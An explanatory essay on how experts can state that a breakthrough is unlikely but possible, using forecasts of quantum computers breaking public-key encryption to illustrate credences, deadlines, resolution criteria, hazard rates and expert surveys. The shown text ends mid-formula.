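# How experts can say that a technical breakthrough is unlikely but not impossible

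## What it means to call a breakthrough unlikely but possible

Scientists and engineers are often asked about a breakthrough that they do not expect but cannot rule out. Answering "no" overstates what they know, while "it's possible" could mean a 50% chance or one close to zero. Forecasting researchers study how to express such judgements as numbers, and psychologists study how people interpret words like "unlikely" when experts use them.

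In spring 2026, Craig Gidney, a Google researcher who estimates how large a quantum computer would need to be to break encryption, put the chance that a machine able to break today's encryption will exist by 2030 at about 10%. According to the news site Decrypt, he would bet against it, but he still wanted the world to finish replacing the vulnerable encryption by 2029. He was 90% confident that people would make fun of him in 2030.

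Gidney's statements are consistent with one another. A few weeks later, in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) defined his terms. He did not think it "likely (as in >50% chance)" that such computers could exist within years, but he did think it "possible (as in >10% chance)". On that scale, anything between 10% and 50% is possible but not likely, and his spring estimate of about 10% for 2030 is at the bottom of that range. The June wording does not replace that estimate, because "within years" is a vaguer deadline than 2030 and ">10%" gives only a minimum.

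### The machine and the migration

Secure connections on the internet usually begin with public-key encryption, which lets two parties who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. Its security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to create but very hard to solve. To break RSA, the older of the two main systems, an attacker must recover two large prime numbers from their product. To break elliptic curve cryptography (ECC), the attacker must find a secret number that connects two points on a curve. Andersen and Greplova (2026), in *Expert commentary*, describe ECC as the more common system online today. Ordinary computers might need billions of years to solve either problem. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor devised an algorithm that a powerful enough quantum computer could use to solve either one in minutes, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the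 road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* (2026).

A quantum computer large and reliable enough to carry out that attack is called a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, or CRQC. Its owner could read bank traffic and private messages, steal cryptocurrency, and forge the digital signatures that phones use to check that a software update is genuine. But symmetric encryption, where both sides already hold the same key, resists quantum attack if the key is long enough, so a phone's encrypted storage should stay safe. The digital-rights group EFF explains that the vulnerabilities are in how people exchange those keys and how they authenticate software.

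Nobody has built a CRQC, mainly because quantum computers make too many mistakes. Gidney (2026), in *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize*, puts the error rate of current machines at around one per thousand gates (elementary operations), while a real attack needs billions of gates. The only known way to run that many gates reliably is quantum error correction, which spreads one reliable "logical" qubit (the quantum counterpart of a bit) over many unreliable physical ones. The best-known method uses a few hundred to a few thousand physical qubits for each logical one. Google's researchers estimated in March 2026 that 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic curve key in 18 minutes. Google's best processor at that time had 105 physical qubits, according to Physics World.

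The estimated number of qubits needed has been falling fast, though. Several years ago experts thought that breaking RSA with a standard 2048-bit key would take tens of millions of physical qubits. The figure dropped to a million in 2025 and to 100,000 by February 2026. The Californian start-up Oratomic then published a design with 10,000. The largest array of neutral-atom qubits already has 6,100 atoms, but nobody has used it for computation, and a 10,000-qubit machine of Oratomic's design would take about three years to break a single elliptic curve key and more than a century to break an RSA one. In October 2026 the company Alice & Bob estimated that 22,593 of its "cat qubits", which have built-in protection against one kind of error, could factor an RSA-2048 key in 3.14 days (Ur Rehman, 2026, *Alice & Bob Estimates 22,593 Qubits to Break RSA-2048*). All of these estimates are for machines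 that do not exist, and they rest on different assumptions about future hardware.

The chance is not close to zero, partly because error correction can improve suddenly. Gidney (2025), in *Quantum Error Correction goes FOOM*, traces a series of experiments in which one research group stored an ordinary bit on a quantum chip. Half of the stored bits were lost after about 100 microseconds in 2014, 3 milliseconds in 2021, 300 milliseconds in 2023 and two hours in 2024. Protecting a full quantum bit is harder but follows similar arithmetic. Quadrupling the number of physical qubits squares the error rate, so that 0.1% becomes 0.0001%, and the next quadrupling squares it again. This arithmetic leads one to expect a long lull followed by a jump, so slow progress in the past is weak evidence that future progress will be slow.

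A cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) is still unlikely by 2030. Gidney counts three barriers, the quality, quantity and speed of qubits, and he expects only the quality barrier to fall within five years. An attacker would need to overcome all three at once. Adding qubits also brings wiring problems, and new sources of error tend to appear once engineers have fixed the old ones, as happened with cosmic rays.

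Post-quantum migration, the defence against quantum computers, means replacing RSA and elliptic curves with schemes that run on ordinary phones and laptops but should also resist a quantum computer. The US standards agency NIST called for candidate schemes in 2016 and published the first three standards in 2024. Installing them is an enormous job because the old schemes are in browsers, bank systems, cars and chips. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* (2026) sets 2029 as the company's own target for migration. British guidance allows until January 2031 for the high-priority part, according to the cryptographer Eamonn Postlethwaite's summary in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies* (2026).

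Waiting until a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) exists to replace today's encryption would be too late, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it then. Digital signatures, by contrast, are safe until the first CRQC runs, but their replacements have to be in place before that day. Because the replacement work is slow and the potential loss is large, even a 10% chance of a CRQC may be reason enough to start.

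Encryption could also fail without a quantum computer. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged a much faster migration and cited undisclosed discoveries by AI companies, though officials saw no immediate threat. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that some widely used elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack needs no quantum computer. Postlethwaite was more cautious, since no public evidence favours that explanation over a better quantum algorithm or better error correction. If Valsorda is right, the case for migrating is now far stronger, but Gidney's 10% is unchanged because it concerns only the arrival of a quantum computer.

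### What the 10% means

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability between 0 and 1. Gidney's credence in a CRQC by 2030 is about 0.1. Suppose someone with that credence bets $10 at even odds that no CRQC will arrive by then. They expect to win $10 nine times in ten and lose $10 once in ten, an average gain of $8. With a credence of 0.4, they would still expect to gain $2 on average. So a listener who hears "I'd bet against it", with no odds attached, can infer that the speaker's credence is below one half, but not how far below.

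The 90% confidence of being mocked is the 90% chance that no machine appears, combined with the assumption that someone will certainly mock the prediction if none does. It follows from the 10% forecast and adds no second forecast about computers.

Experts on the same subject can hold very different credences. Bernstein (2026), a cryptographer, recalled that in 2023 he had estimated a 50% chance that a secret quantum computer would break RSA-2048 by 2029, and a 50% chance that a public one would do so by 2032. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, has called an early machine a "live possibility" but declines to name a year. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*, he says he is confident in the theory but doesn't know how many years the engineering will take. Gidney's 10% is one informed judgement rather than the settled view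 of the field.

The usual way to judge a probability such as 10% is by calibration, the match between stated probabilities and what happens. If a forecaster gives 10% to a hundred events, about ten of them should happen. If forty happen, the forecaster's 10% was much too low. A single event is very little evidence. If 2030 passes without a CRQC, that was the more likely outcome under a credence of 1%, 10% or 30%. Small samples are nearly as uninformative. If ten independent events each have exactly a 10% chance of happening, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of them happens.

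Forecasters who lack a long record of their own often begin from a base rate, meaning how often events of the same kind have happened before. Suppose that of fifty technologies whose developers promised them within five years, five arrived on time. The base rate is 10%, which is a reasonable first guess for the fifty-first, to be raised or lowered for whatever is special about it. With a CRQC, it is hard to decide what counts as the same kind of event. The 32 years without a success since Shor's algorithm suggest a tiny chance for any one year, but the chance looks much higher if forecasters count how often estimates of the resources needed for the attack have fallen recently.

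A probability also needs a horizon, the period or deadline to which it applies. Without one, "10%" could come from either a relaxed expert or a worried one. As an illustration, suppose an expert gives a CRQC a 10% chance of appearing between spring 2026 and 2030, roughly four years, and the same chance in each later four-year period if none has yet appeared. The chance of at least one within twenty years is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The expert could consistently call a CRQC unlikely by 2030 and nearly an even bet by 2046.

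### Dismissal and false alarm

The best-known case of an expert dismissing a breakthrough is Ernest Rutherford's 1933 speech on atomic power. Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that September that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, read a newspaper report of the speech. Within weeks he conceived the nuclear chain reaction, in which each split nucleus releases neutrons that split others. Physicists in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining reactor in December 1942.

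Rutherford's argument was sound for the method physicists used at the time, which was to split nuclei by firing particles at them. Nearly all the particles missed, so the process consumed far more energy than it released. His mistake was to treat the lack of any known workable method as proof that nobody would find one, and to put no deadline on the claim. "I see no way to do this, and I doubt that anyone will find one within five years" would have held up quite well. His case doesn't show that experts who say no are usually wrong, because people remember his remark only because the breakthrough came, and nobody collects the dismissals that turned out to be right.

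Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, writes that quantum computers do not exist in any useful sense, that engineers have never factored a number larger than 15 with one, and that he is not frightened by the prospect of one destroying encryption. The first point is fair about code-breaking. The second is weaker evidence than it sounds, because results on small numbers are a poor measure of progress. In 2026 a contest awarded one bitcoin for the largest key anyone could break with Shor's algorithm on existing hardware, and the winner announced breaking a 15-bit elliptic curve key. A programmer then replaced the quantum computer's output with random numbers and got indistinguishable results. A key that small can be found by luck, as Gidney had warned the organisers a year earlier. Success or failure on such small problems is therefore little evidence of how far away a machine with working error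 correction is.

It is also hard to say how far Recht and Gidney disagree, because Recht attaches no probability or date to his lack of fear. Someone who puts the chance of a breakthrough at 10% and someone who puts it at 0.01% might both feel calm, but they would give a bank very different advice.

The opposite failure happens when an audience hears a possibility as a forecast. After Google set 2029 as its target for finishing its own precautions, one technology site ran the headline *Google just moved 'Q-Day' to 2029* (devtake, undated), "Q-Day" being the popular name for the day a quantum computer breaks encryption. Further down the page, the writer concedes that nothing proves such a computer will arrive that year. *On Quantum Timelines*, by the security firm PQShield, complains of a run of such headlines about Google and the internet company Cloudflare, and points out that both had announced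 deadlines for their own migration. If 2029 passes without a Q-Day, readers of those headlines may well conclude that Google's prediction was wrong, although Google never predicted that Q-Day would come that year.

This helps to explain why Gidney expects mockery. Aaronson (2026), in *Before we start on quantum*, tells the story from the expert's side. A man spends twenty years telling his neighbours that he sees no wolf near town, and when he finally points to one, they accuse him of crying wolf. They hadn't understood that someone could believe in wolves and report, week by week, how near they are.

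### The parts of a complete statement

To avoid both failures, an expert has to name the event, give a date and a probability, present the evidence, and keep the advice separate from the rest. Gidney puts the probability that a CRQC will exist by 2030 at about 10%. His evidence is that the attack needs fewer resources than it used to and that error correction has recently improved sharply, which he weighs against the remaining barriers. Separately, he advises finishing migration by 2029.

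Most of the confusion above comes from a missing or misplaced part. Rutherford offered evidence about one method but gave no date or probability. Recht also omits both. The headline writer took a date from Google's advice to itself and presented it as the date of the event.

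## Defining the event and the deadline

Even a forecast with a date can mislead people if they cannot tell which event the expert means. In November 2025, in his blog post *Quantum computing*, Aaronson listed about ten recent advances. One was Quantinuum's 98-qubit machine, Helios, whose two-qubit gates have a fidelity (roughly, a success rate) of 99.92%. Another company had reached 99.99%, though as far as he knew not yet in a machine with dozens of qubits. Given this "staggering rate of hardware progress", he thought it a "live possibility" that a fault-tolerant quantum computer would run Shor's algorithm before the next US presidential election, due on 7 November 2028. A fault-tolerant computer uses error correction to keep its results reliable even though its parts make mistakes.

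### How the remark grew

Gil Kalai, a mathematician and prominent sceptic of quantum computing, told his readers that Aaronson "now gives a good chance" of such a machine. *Bitcoin Quantum Threat* (2025), an article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, was headlined "Top Expert Predicts Breakthrough Before Next US Election". It opened with the timeline for a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), though Aaronson had given no date for one, and described Bitcoin as "in the crosshairs". Other cryptocurrency sites quoted Aaronson in stories about an Ethereum co-founder's warning, under headlines about something that "could spell disaster for Bitcoin".

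In the comments under the post, a reader asked Aaronson whether he meant broken encryption or only a small demonstration. He answered that if a fully fault-tolerant run of Shor's algorithm factored even 15 into 3 × 5 before the election, he would consider the possibility realized. Another reader, Chaoyang Lu, asked for his best guess at the error rate, the number of logical qubits and the number to be factored. Aaronson declined to be that specific, "except maybe to make the safest prediction", that the numbers factored would include 15.

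The post did not rule out Kalai's version because it put no number on "live possibility," so a reader could take the phrase to mean 50%. The MEXC headline makes a stronger claim by using "predicts," since most people predict only what they think will probably happen.

Writers could link Aaronson's remark to Bitcoin because he also didn't specify the size of the problem. He named Shor's algorithm, which applies equally to the number 15 and to the 256-bit keys that protect Bitcoin, and writers who cared about Bitcoin assumed he meant keys of that size. Further down, the MEXC article does concede that his remark does not mean a Bitcoin-breaking machine is guaranteed on that schedule. The headline correctly reproduced the deadline, which was the only part Aaronson had stated exactly.

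A year later, Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells", and that some of their algorithms would break cryptosystems now in use. He didn't say which systems or when. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that many of that month's early rumours came from people misreading this remark. Some people were soon saying "cracked", as if the break had already happened.

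### Writing resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the written conditions used to decide whether the event has happened. They work if two people who otherwise disagree would agree, the day after the deadline, about who was right.

Aaronson's clarification comes close to this, but it depends heavily on the words "fully fault-tolerant". Without them, the event has already happened. *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms* (2025) recounts how IBM researchers factored 15 in 2001 with seven qubits in a liquid and no fault tolerance. Later teams factored 15 with light and with trapped ions, and one experiment with light factored 21, slightly above the limit of 15 that Recht gives.

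Hardware is now close enough to the threshold for the exact wording to matter. In March 2026, *Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms* described two complete algorithms, neither of them Shor's, run on Quantinuum machines using only fault-tolerant parts. One did about as well as an unprotected version on up to eight logical qubits and still beat random guessing on twelve. In December, *Real-time decoding of quantum kirigami for fast computation with a high-rate code* (Potter, 2026) reported a demonstration on Helios that stored eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones while a graphics processor worked out the errors as the computation ran. The demonstrated operations are enough, in principle, to build any quantum algorithm. No team appears to have reported factoring 15 in this way yet.

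If a team announces the breakthrough next year, critics could ask whether error correction should count if it does no better than an unprotected circuit, or whether the team used the known factors to simplify its circuit. They could also ask whether the quantum computer contributed anything, since random guessing can match its output. Shor's algorithm works by finding how often a pattern repeats. The powers of 7, divided by 15, leave the remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then repeat. If the machine reads out only two bits, a perfect machine would produce each of the four possible outputs a quarter of the time, which is the same distribution as two coin flips.

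Criteria that deal with these disputes might read:

> By the end of 7 November 2028, a research team has used Shor's algorithm on a quantum computer to factor 15 or a larger number. Error correction protected every logical operation. The team did not use the factors to design the circuit, and the circuit's output differed from random numbers by a margin the team had set in advance. Two referees, chosen now by both sides, will decide from the papers available in March 2029.

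The last sentence allows for a run in October 2028 that the team publishes the following January. It also excludes secret machines, which matter greatly to anyone with secrets to protect. Bernstein gave separate dates for a secret machine and a public one, three years apart. Gidney's 10% is for a machine that exists, so it seems to include a secret one.

### Nested events

Much of the confusion over Aaronson's remark comes from treating several events as one. The events form a chain, each requiring the one before it.

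| Event | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| First demonstration | A fault-tolerant quantum computer uses Shor's algorithm to factor 15 or solve any harder problem |
| First broken real key | Such a machine recovers a secret key of a size in everyday use, such as 256-bit ECC or 2048-bit RSA |
| Cheap, routine attacks | Customers can have keys of that size broken within a day for less than $10,000 each |

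The words "or solve any harder problem" cover a machine that breaks an elliptic curve key before it has factored 15. Without those words, the second event could happen before the first.

For any one deadline, each row's probability can be no higher than that of the row above. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an expert gives the first demonstration a 60% chance by the end of 2029, and thinks that if it happens there is a one-in-six chance that someone also breaks a real key by then. The probability of a broken real key is 0.6 × 1/6, or 10%. If routine attacks would follow by the same date in one of ten such cases, their probability is 1%. The expert can therefore, without contradiction, expect the demonstration, think a broken key unlikely and think routine attacks very unlikely. The Bitcoin articles applied Aaronson's words about the first row to the second, for which he had offered no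 estimate.

People disagree about how much the probability falls between the first two rows. Aaronson thinks that once a fault-tolerant machine has factored 15, the rest is "mostly a predictable matter" of adding qubits, and he finds it hard to see what would stop it. The investor Haseeb Qureshi, whom MEXC quotes, replied to the alarm by saying that numbers with hundreds of digits would still take a "huge degree of scaling and engineering".

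The physicist John Preskill (2025) estimates that today's machines can run thousands of two-qubit operations, far short of the billions that an attack needs. Some designs that exist only on paper would be modest steps toward that goal. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing with Trapped Ions* (2026) describes one that could factor a 30-bit number such as 1,071,514,531 in less than a day. An ordinary laptop can do this at once. The gap in qubits is narrower. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), the Oratomic estimate, notes that experimenters have already computed with hundreds of atoms. "Possible" in that title means that a design exists on paper, with no probability or date attached.

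Aaronson and Qureshi may both be right, because a predictable process can still take many years. Forecasters on the site Metaculus predict when someone will first use Shor's algorithm to factor a number from the RSA challenge, a published list of large numbers. This event falls between the first two rows. In November 2025 they expected it around the mid-2030s, with a wide spread. Alex Pruden, who runs a company that works on quantum threats to cryptocurrency, objected that the site does not separate experts from other forecasters. His concern is fair, but the forecasting question is much clearer than most of the headlines.

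### Fixing the deadline and the conditions

"By 2030" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. Valsorda (2026) wrote in April that a 2029 deadline was 33 months away, which is correct for the start of 2029. Counting to the end of the year gives almost 45 months. The difference is a quarter of a forecast that covers about four years. A deadline tied to another event can also move. Aaronson, who used an election as his deadline, joked that it might be cancelled.

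Gidney avoided these problems in a comment under a December 2025 post by Aaronson. He gave a chance of more than 90% that at least one group would reach an error rate of one in a trillion per logical Clifford gate (a common type of basic operation) before 2030. "Before 2030" sets the deadline at the end of 2029, and "at least one group" means that any group's success counts. He chose the threshold because sceptics such as Kalai expect some unknown source of error to defeat large machines. At one in a trillion, ordinary errors would be so rare that an unknown kind would be obvious without statistics.

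Words like "soon" and "imminent" are worse than an ambiguous year, because the dates they refer to change as time passes. Aaronson said that large-scale quantum computing wasn't imminent, then said a decade later that it plausibly was, and people asked why he had reversed himself. A friend of his paraphrased the complaint as "A decade ago you said you were 35. Now you say you're 45." Someone who has always expected a large-scale quantum computer around 2030 would have called it distant in 2015 and close in 2025 without changing their mind.

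Many forecasts also depend on a condition. In *Quantum fault-tolerance milestones dropping like atoms*, Aaronson expected useful fault-tolerant machines within a decade if hardware kept improving at its recent rate. Writing down that rate would make the condition testable. In an earlier post, *And yet quantum computing continues to progress*, he thought it would be surprising if the field couldn't have hundreds of fault-tolerant qubits within a decade, "if we really wanted that". This condition is much harder to check, because if the qubits never arrive, a defender of the forecast can always say that people didn't want them enough.

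A claim about what people could do is different from a claim about what they will do. Aaronson (2023), in *Staggering toward quantum fault-tolerance*, wrote that the first demonstrations of Shor's algorithm "should now be possible". Three years later, nobody seems to have run a fully fault-tolerant one, perhaps partly because researchers have found other experiments more interesting than factoring 15.

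A listener who needs one overall probability has to include the chance that the condition fails. Suppose an expert gives a CRQC a 15% chance by some date if funding continues and 2% if it stops, and gives funding an 80% chance of continuing. The overall probability is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 2%, or 12.4%. If the expert says only "15%, if funding continues" and funding stops, nobody can score the forecast.

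### From one horizon to another

Different listeners care about different dates, so people often need to convert a forecast from one horizon to another. The simplest method uses the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next year given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate *h* is the same every year, the chance that the event does not happen within four years is (1 − *h*)⁴. If an expert gives the event a 10% chance over four years, then (1 − *h*)⁴ = 0.9, so *h* is about 2.6% a year. The chance of the event over ten years is then 1 − 0.974¹⁰, or about 23%.

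Multiplying 2.5% by the number of years gives 25% over ten years, which is close enough, but 100% over forty years, when the correct answer at a constant hazard is 65%. An unclear "by 2030" also affects the estimate, because at the same hazard a 10% chance over four years becomes about 12% over five.

A constant hazard poorly describes a technology that people must first build up. Engineers with a 98-qubit machine have almost no chance of breaking a real key next year, but their chances improve as they add qubits and reduce errors, so the hazard starts near zero and climbs. A constant hazard suits a radioactive atom, whose chance of decaying in the next year doesn't depend on its age. The table compares a constant hazard with one that starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point every year.

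| Years from now | Chance so far, constant hazard of 2.6% | Chance so far, rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 1% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 23% | 43% |
| 15 | 33% | 72% |

Two experts with these views would give the same answer about the next four years but very different answers about the next fifteen. A listener can discover the difference by asking about a second deadline. The rising column is only an illustration. If engineers met an obstacle they could not get past, or if investors lost patience, the hazard would level off or fall.

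### The Green–Valsorda wager

In 2026 the cryptographers Matthew Green and Filippo Valsorda made a public bet that shows how well a few written terms can define an event and its deadline. The bet concerns two methods that computers use to agree on a secret key. X25519 relies on an elliptic curve, so a large quantum computer could break it. ML-KEM-768, a new scheme meant to resist quantum computers, relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Many internet connections now use both methods together, so an attacker has to break both.

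The wager is on which will be broken first by 31 December 2040, X25519 or ML-KEM-768. According to a summary on the developer site daily.dev, Green bets on mathematicians attacking lattices, Valsorda bets on quantum computers, and the loser of the main wager donates $5,000 to charity. *The 2040 Cryptography Wager*, by Hall, who put $1,000 of his own on Valsorda's side, requires a practical break on a real physical machine, not just a theoretical paper. X25519 must be broken by Shor's algorithm, and ML-KEM-768 by an attack on lattices with ordinary computers.

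A second wager, for $1,000, covers the case where lattice-based cryptography is weakened but not broken. Green wins it if ML-KEM-768 falls below 128-bit security, meaning that the best attack would need fewer than about 2¹²⁸ steps. By Hall's account, either NIST or academic consensus can establish this. Academic consensus can be hard to determine, and the terms name arbiters and include a section on evidence. Under the loosest clause, which has the smallest stake, Valsorda buys Green "a reasonable round of drinks" if, by the deadline, experts no longer consider the smaller ML-KEM-512 secure enough for new systems.

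The terms exclude programming mistakes and side channels, which leak information through things like the time a computer takes to do a calculation. When figsoda posted the wager, described in *A bet on whether ML-KEM-768 or X25519 will break first*, to a programmers' forum, one reader objected that this leaves out the main reason for using both methods together, which is that new software tends to have bugs. Another replied that counting bugs would make him triple his bet on the new schemes alone, because he finds them easier to program safely. The exclusion limits the bet to a clear question about mathematics and machines, but someone choosing software also needs to consider bugs and side channels.

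If neither scheme breaks by the end of 2040, nobody pays. A reader on the forum thought this was the most likely outcome, at about 60%. He gave one scheme a 15% chance of breaking and the other 30%, and multiplied 0.85 by 0.7. Multiplying assumes that the two breaks are independent, but the assumption hardly matters here, because with those two estimates the chance that both schemes survive must be between 55% and 70%.

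Because the wager can end in a draw, Valsorda's side is a good bet for anyone who thinks X25519 is more likely than ML-KEM-768 to break first, even if they put the chances at 3% and 1%. Taking that side therefore doesn't show that someone thinks a quantum computer is likely. A quantum computer also takes years to build, while a new attack on lattices could come from a single idea in any year, so a roughly constant hazard rate fits the lattice threat better than the quantum one.

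*SC Media's Cryptographers bet on quantum computing's impact on encryption* misreported the bet despite its careful terms, swapping the two sides and describing Valsorda as betting against the lattice scheme. This mistake is easy to correct because anyone can look up the terms, whereas readers of Aaronson's phrase "live possibility" had to search blog comments to find out what he meant.

The AI companies' undisclosed discoveries of December 2026 unexpectedly tested the definition. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) recounts that the US government would not name the affected schemes. An undisclosed weakness is not yet a practical break on a real machine, so the announcement alone does not decide the outcome. If Valsorda's suspicion about elliptic curves is right, X25519 might one day be broken without a quantum computer. Valsorda would not win in that case under the terms Hall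 describes, although the people who rely on X25519 would be just as exposed.

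## Arriving at a small probability

After defining the event and the deadline, an expert still has to estimate a probability. Insurers estimate the chance of a fire by counting past fires, but nobody has built a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), so an expert has to reason from similar cases, the steps that remain, or colleagues' opinions.

### Similar cases

To calculate a base rate, a forecaster needs a comparison class, which is a set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar. For a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), there may be hardly any similar cases. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) quotes an expert who found the probability very hard to estimate because so few engineering projects have overcome problems this difficult.

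One crude reference class is the set of years in which someone might have succeeded and didn't. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such records. After *n* years without a success, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). No one has succeeded in the 32 years since Shor published his algorithm, so the rule gives a chance of 4/37, or about 11%, for the next four years.

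The result's closeness to Gidney's 10% depends on the starting year. Counting from 1981, when Richard Feynman proposed computing with quantum systems, gives 8%. Counting from 2001, when IBM researchers factored 15, gives 13%. Someone who thinks serious attempts only became possible in 2024, when Google's Willow chip showed error correction improving with more qubits, would get 57%. Like a constant hazard rate, the rule also does not account for the gradual build-up of the hardware.

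Forecasters can also extend a trend, but they have to choose which one. The research organisation MITRE used the trend in quantum volume, a measure that combines the number of qubits with how reliably they work. MITRE concluded that a machine able to break RSA-2048 was unlikely before 2055–2060, according to The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Computing is a Long-Term Cybersecurity Risk, But Deserves Immediate Attention*. MITRE also noted that more optimistic experts, who expect better error correction and algorithms, think 2035 is possible.

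The trend in resource estimates looks much faster, but it is hard to convert into years. Aaronson's *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits* discusses a design that cut the previous estimate tenfold by using a different family of error-correcting codes. He had "no idea" how much this shortened the timeline, but suggested perhaps a few months. He had already assumed that better codes would reduce the cost. A forecaster whose 10% already includes such improvements should raise it only if progress is faster than expected.

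### Necessary steps and alternative routes

Another method is to split the event into things that must all happen. Gidney's three barriers are the quality, quantity and speed of qubits. An expert might give a 50% chance that some machine will have good enough qubits by 2030, a 40% chance that some machine will have enough of them, and a 50% chance that some machine will be fast enough. Multiplying these figures, which are invented and not Gidney's, gives 10%.

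The multiplication is correct only if the three barriers are independent. More investment might help overcome all of them. If the expert thinks that quantity has a 60% chance once quality is solved, and speed an 80% chance once both are, the answer is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24%. But different kinds of machine may overcome different barriers. Superconducting qubits are fast but hard to build in large numbers, while arrays of neutral atoms already contain thousands of qubits but work slowly. Breaking a key takes a single machine that is both fast and large, so the true chance could be well under 10%. The original three figures are compatible with any answer from 0 to 40%.

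Multiplying the probabilities of many steps as if the steps were independent usually makes the answer too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him even odds at each stage, for an overall chance of about 2%. Trump won, which doesn't by itself refute a 2% forecast, but the method was clearly flawed, because a candidate who survives three stages has probably shown some strength that will help in the fourth. Each probability should therefore assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. Long lists are also suspect, because anyone can make an event look nearly impossible by cutting it into enough pieces and giving each piece a probability of 80%.

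Leaving out alternative routes causes the same error. Suppose five hardware designs each have a 3% chance of producing a CRQC by 2030. An expert who studies only one will say 3%. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 14% if their outcomes are independent, but 3% if they would all succeed or fail together. Rutherford made this mistake when he judged atomic power by the one method he knew. Secret projects could also produce a CRQC. In the survey that Mosca and Piani ran a year later, most of the 22 experts who answered a question about covert research thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more.

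Splitting the problem helps by showing when progress on one step makes another harder. NESO, the operator of Great Britain's electricity system, has a prototype forecasting tool that estimates the resources for an attack separately from the dates. When its developers added a newer factoring algorithm, the attack needed about 3.5 times fewer qubits but took roughly 40 times longer. Someone tracking only the number of qubits would count this as a large step forward.

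### Asking several experts

Michele Mosca and Marco Piani of the company evolutionQ run the best-known survey on this question with the Global Risk Institute in Canada. (Mosca once put the chance of a quantum break by 2026 at one in seven.) Since 2019 they have asked how likely it is that, within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, someone will build a quantum computer that can factor a 2048-bit number in less than 24 hours. This event is narrower than Gidney's. It excludes Oratomic's 10,000-qubit design, which would need more than a century to break an RSA key.

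The experts choose from seven answers, ranging from "extremely unlikely" (below 1%) to "extremely likely" (above 99%). The middle answer covers 30% to 70%, while "very unlikely" covers only 1% to 5%. Mosca and Piani chose unequal ranges because a rise from below 1% to a few per cent matters more to someone managing a serious risk than a rise from 30% to 35%.

The latest edition of the survey, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (March 2026), reports answers from 26 experts. On average, the experts put the chance of a CRQC at 28–49% within 10 years and 51–70% within 15. Marin Ivezic, a security consultant, gives more of the breakdown in a 2026 review with the same title. The counts below follow from his figures for the next 10 years.

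| Answer | Experts | Lower end of band | Upper end of band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very unlikely | 7 | 0% or 1% | 1% or 5% |
| Unlikely | 6 | 5% | 30% |
| Neither likely nor unlikely | 7 | 30% | 70% |
| Likely | 4 | 70% | 95% |
| Very likely | 1 | 95% | 99% |
| Extremely likely | 1 | 99% | 100% |

Averaging the lower ends of the bands gives 28%, and averaging the upper ends gives 49%. The gap between these averages measures only the width of the bands. The experts disagree by much more than that, since seven of them answered below 5% and two above 95%.

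An average can also be far from what most experts think. In the 2024 survey of 32 experts, the average probability for the next five years was roughly 5% using the lower ends of the experts' ranges and about 14% using the upper ends. Gidney's 10% is between the two. But more than half of the experts answered "extremely unlikely", meaning below 1%, so the average was at least five times as high as the median. Only three experts answered about 50% or higher, and they account for about half of the 14%.

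A good summary would report both the median and the average, along with the number of experts in each band, because either figure alone could mislead. Using only the median would lose anything the three optimists might know that the others don't, and using only the average would give the optimists' answers a lot of weight even if they had misread the question.

The ten-year average, taking the upper end of each expert's band, rose from 34% in 2024 to 49% in 2025. Ivezic doubts that anyone can separate this rise from noise, because the panel had shrunk to 26 and a few changed answers can move the result. One expert moving from "unlikely" to the middle band adds about 1.5 points, so a 15-point rise would take around ten such moves. That is more than a few, but different people also took part in the two surveys. The average had already been rising, from 27% in 2022 to 31% in 2023, according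 to Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary* (2023).

The choice of experts also matters. None of the 26 was based in China, and few came from the companies building the machines. Mosca and Piani disclose that evolutionQ sells products that protect against quantum attacks. That is a reason to look at the breakdown of answers as well as the headline figure, though it is not evidence that they distorted the answers. The survey also closed before several large reductions in estimates of the hardware needed, including the one Aaronson discussed.

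### The chance that the argument is wrong

The methods so far suit probabilities of around 1% or 10%. Scientists sometimes give far smaller ones, such as one in a billion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that such a figure is the probability of the event assuming the scientist's argument is sound. The argument may contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake is usually much larger than one in a billion.

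Let X be the event and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

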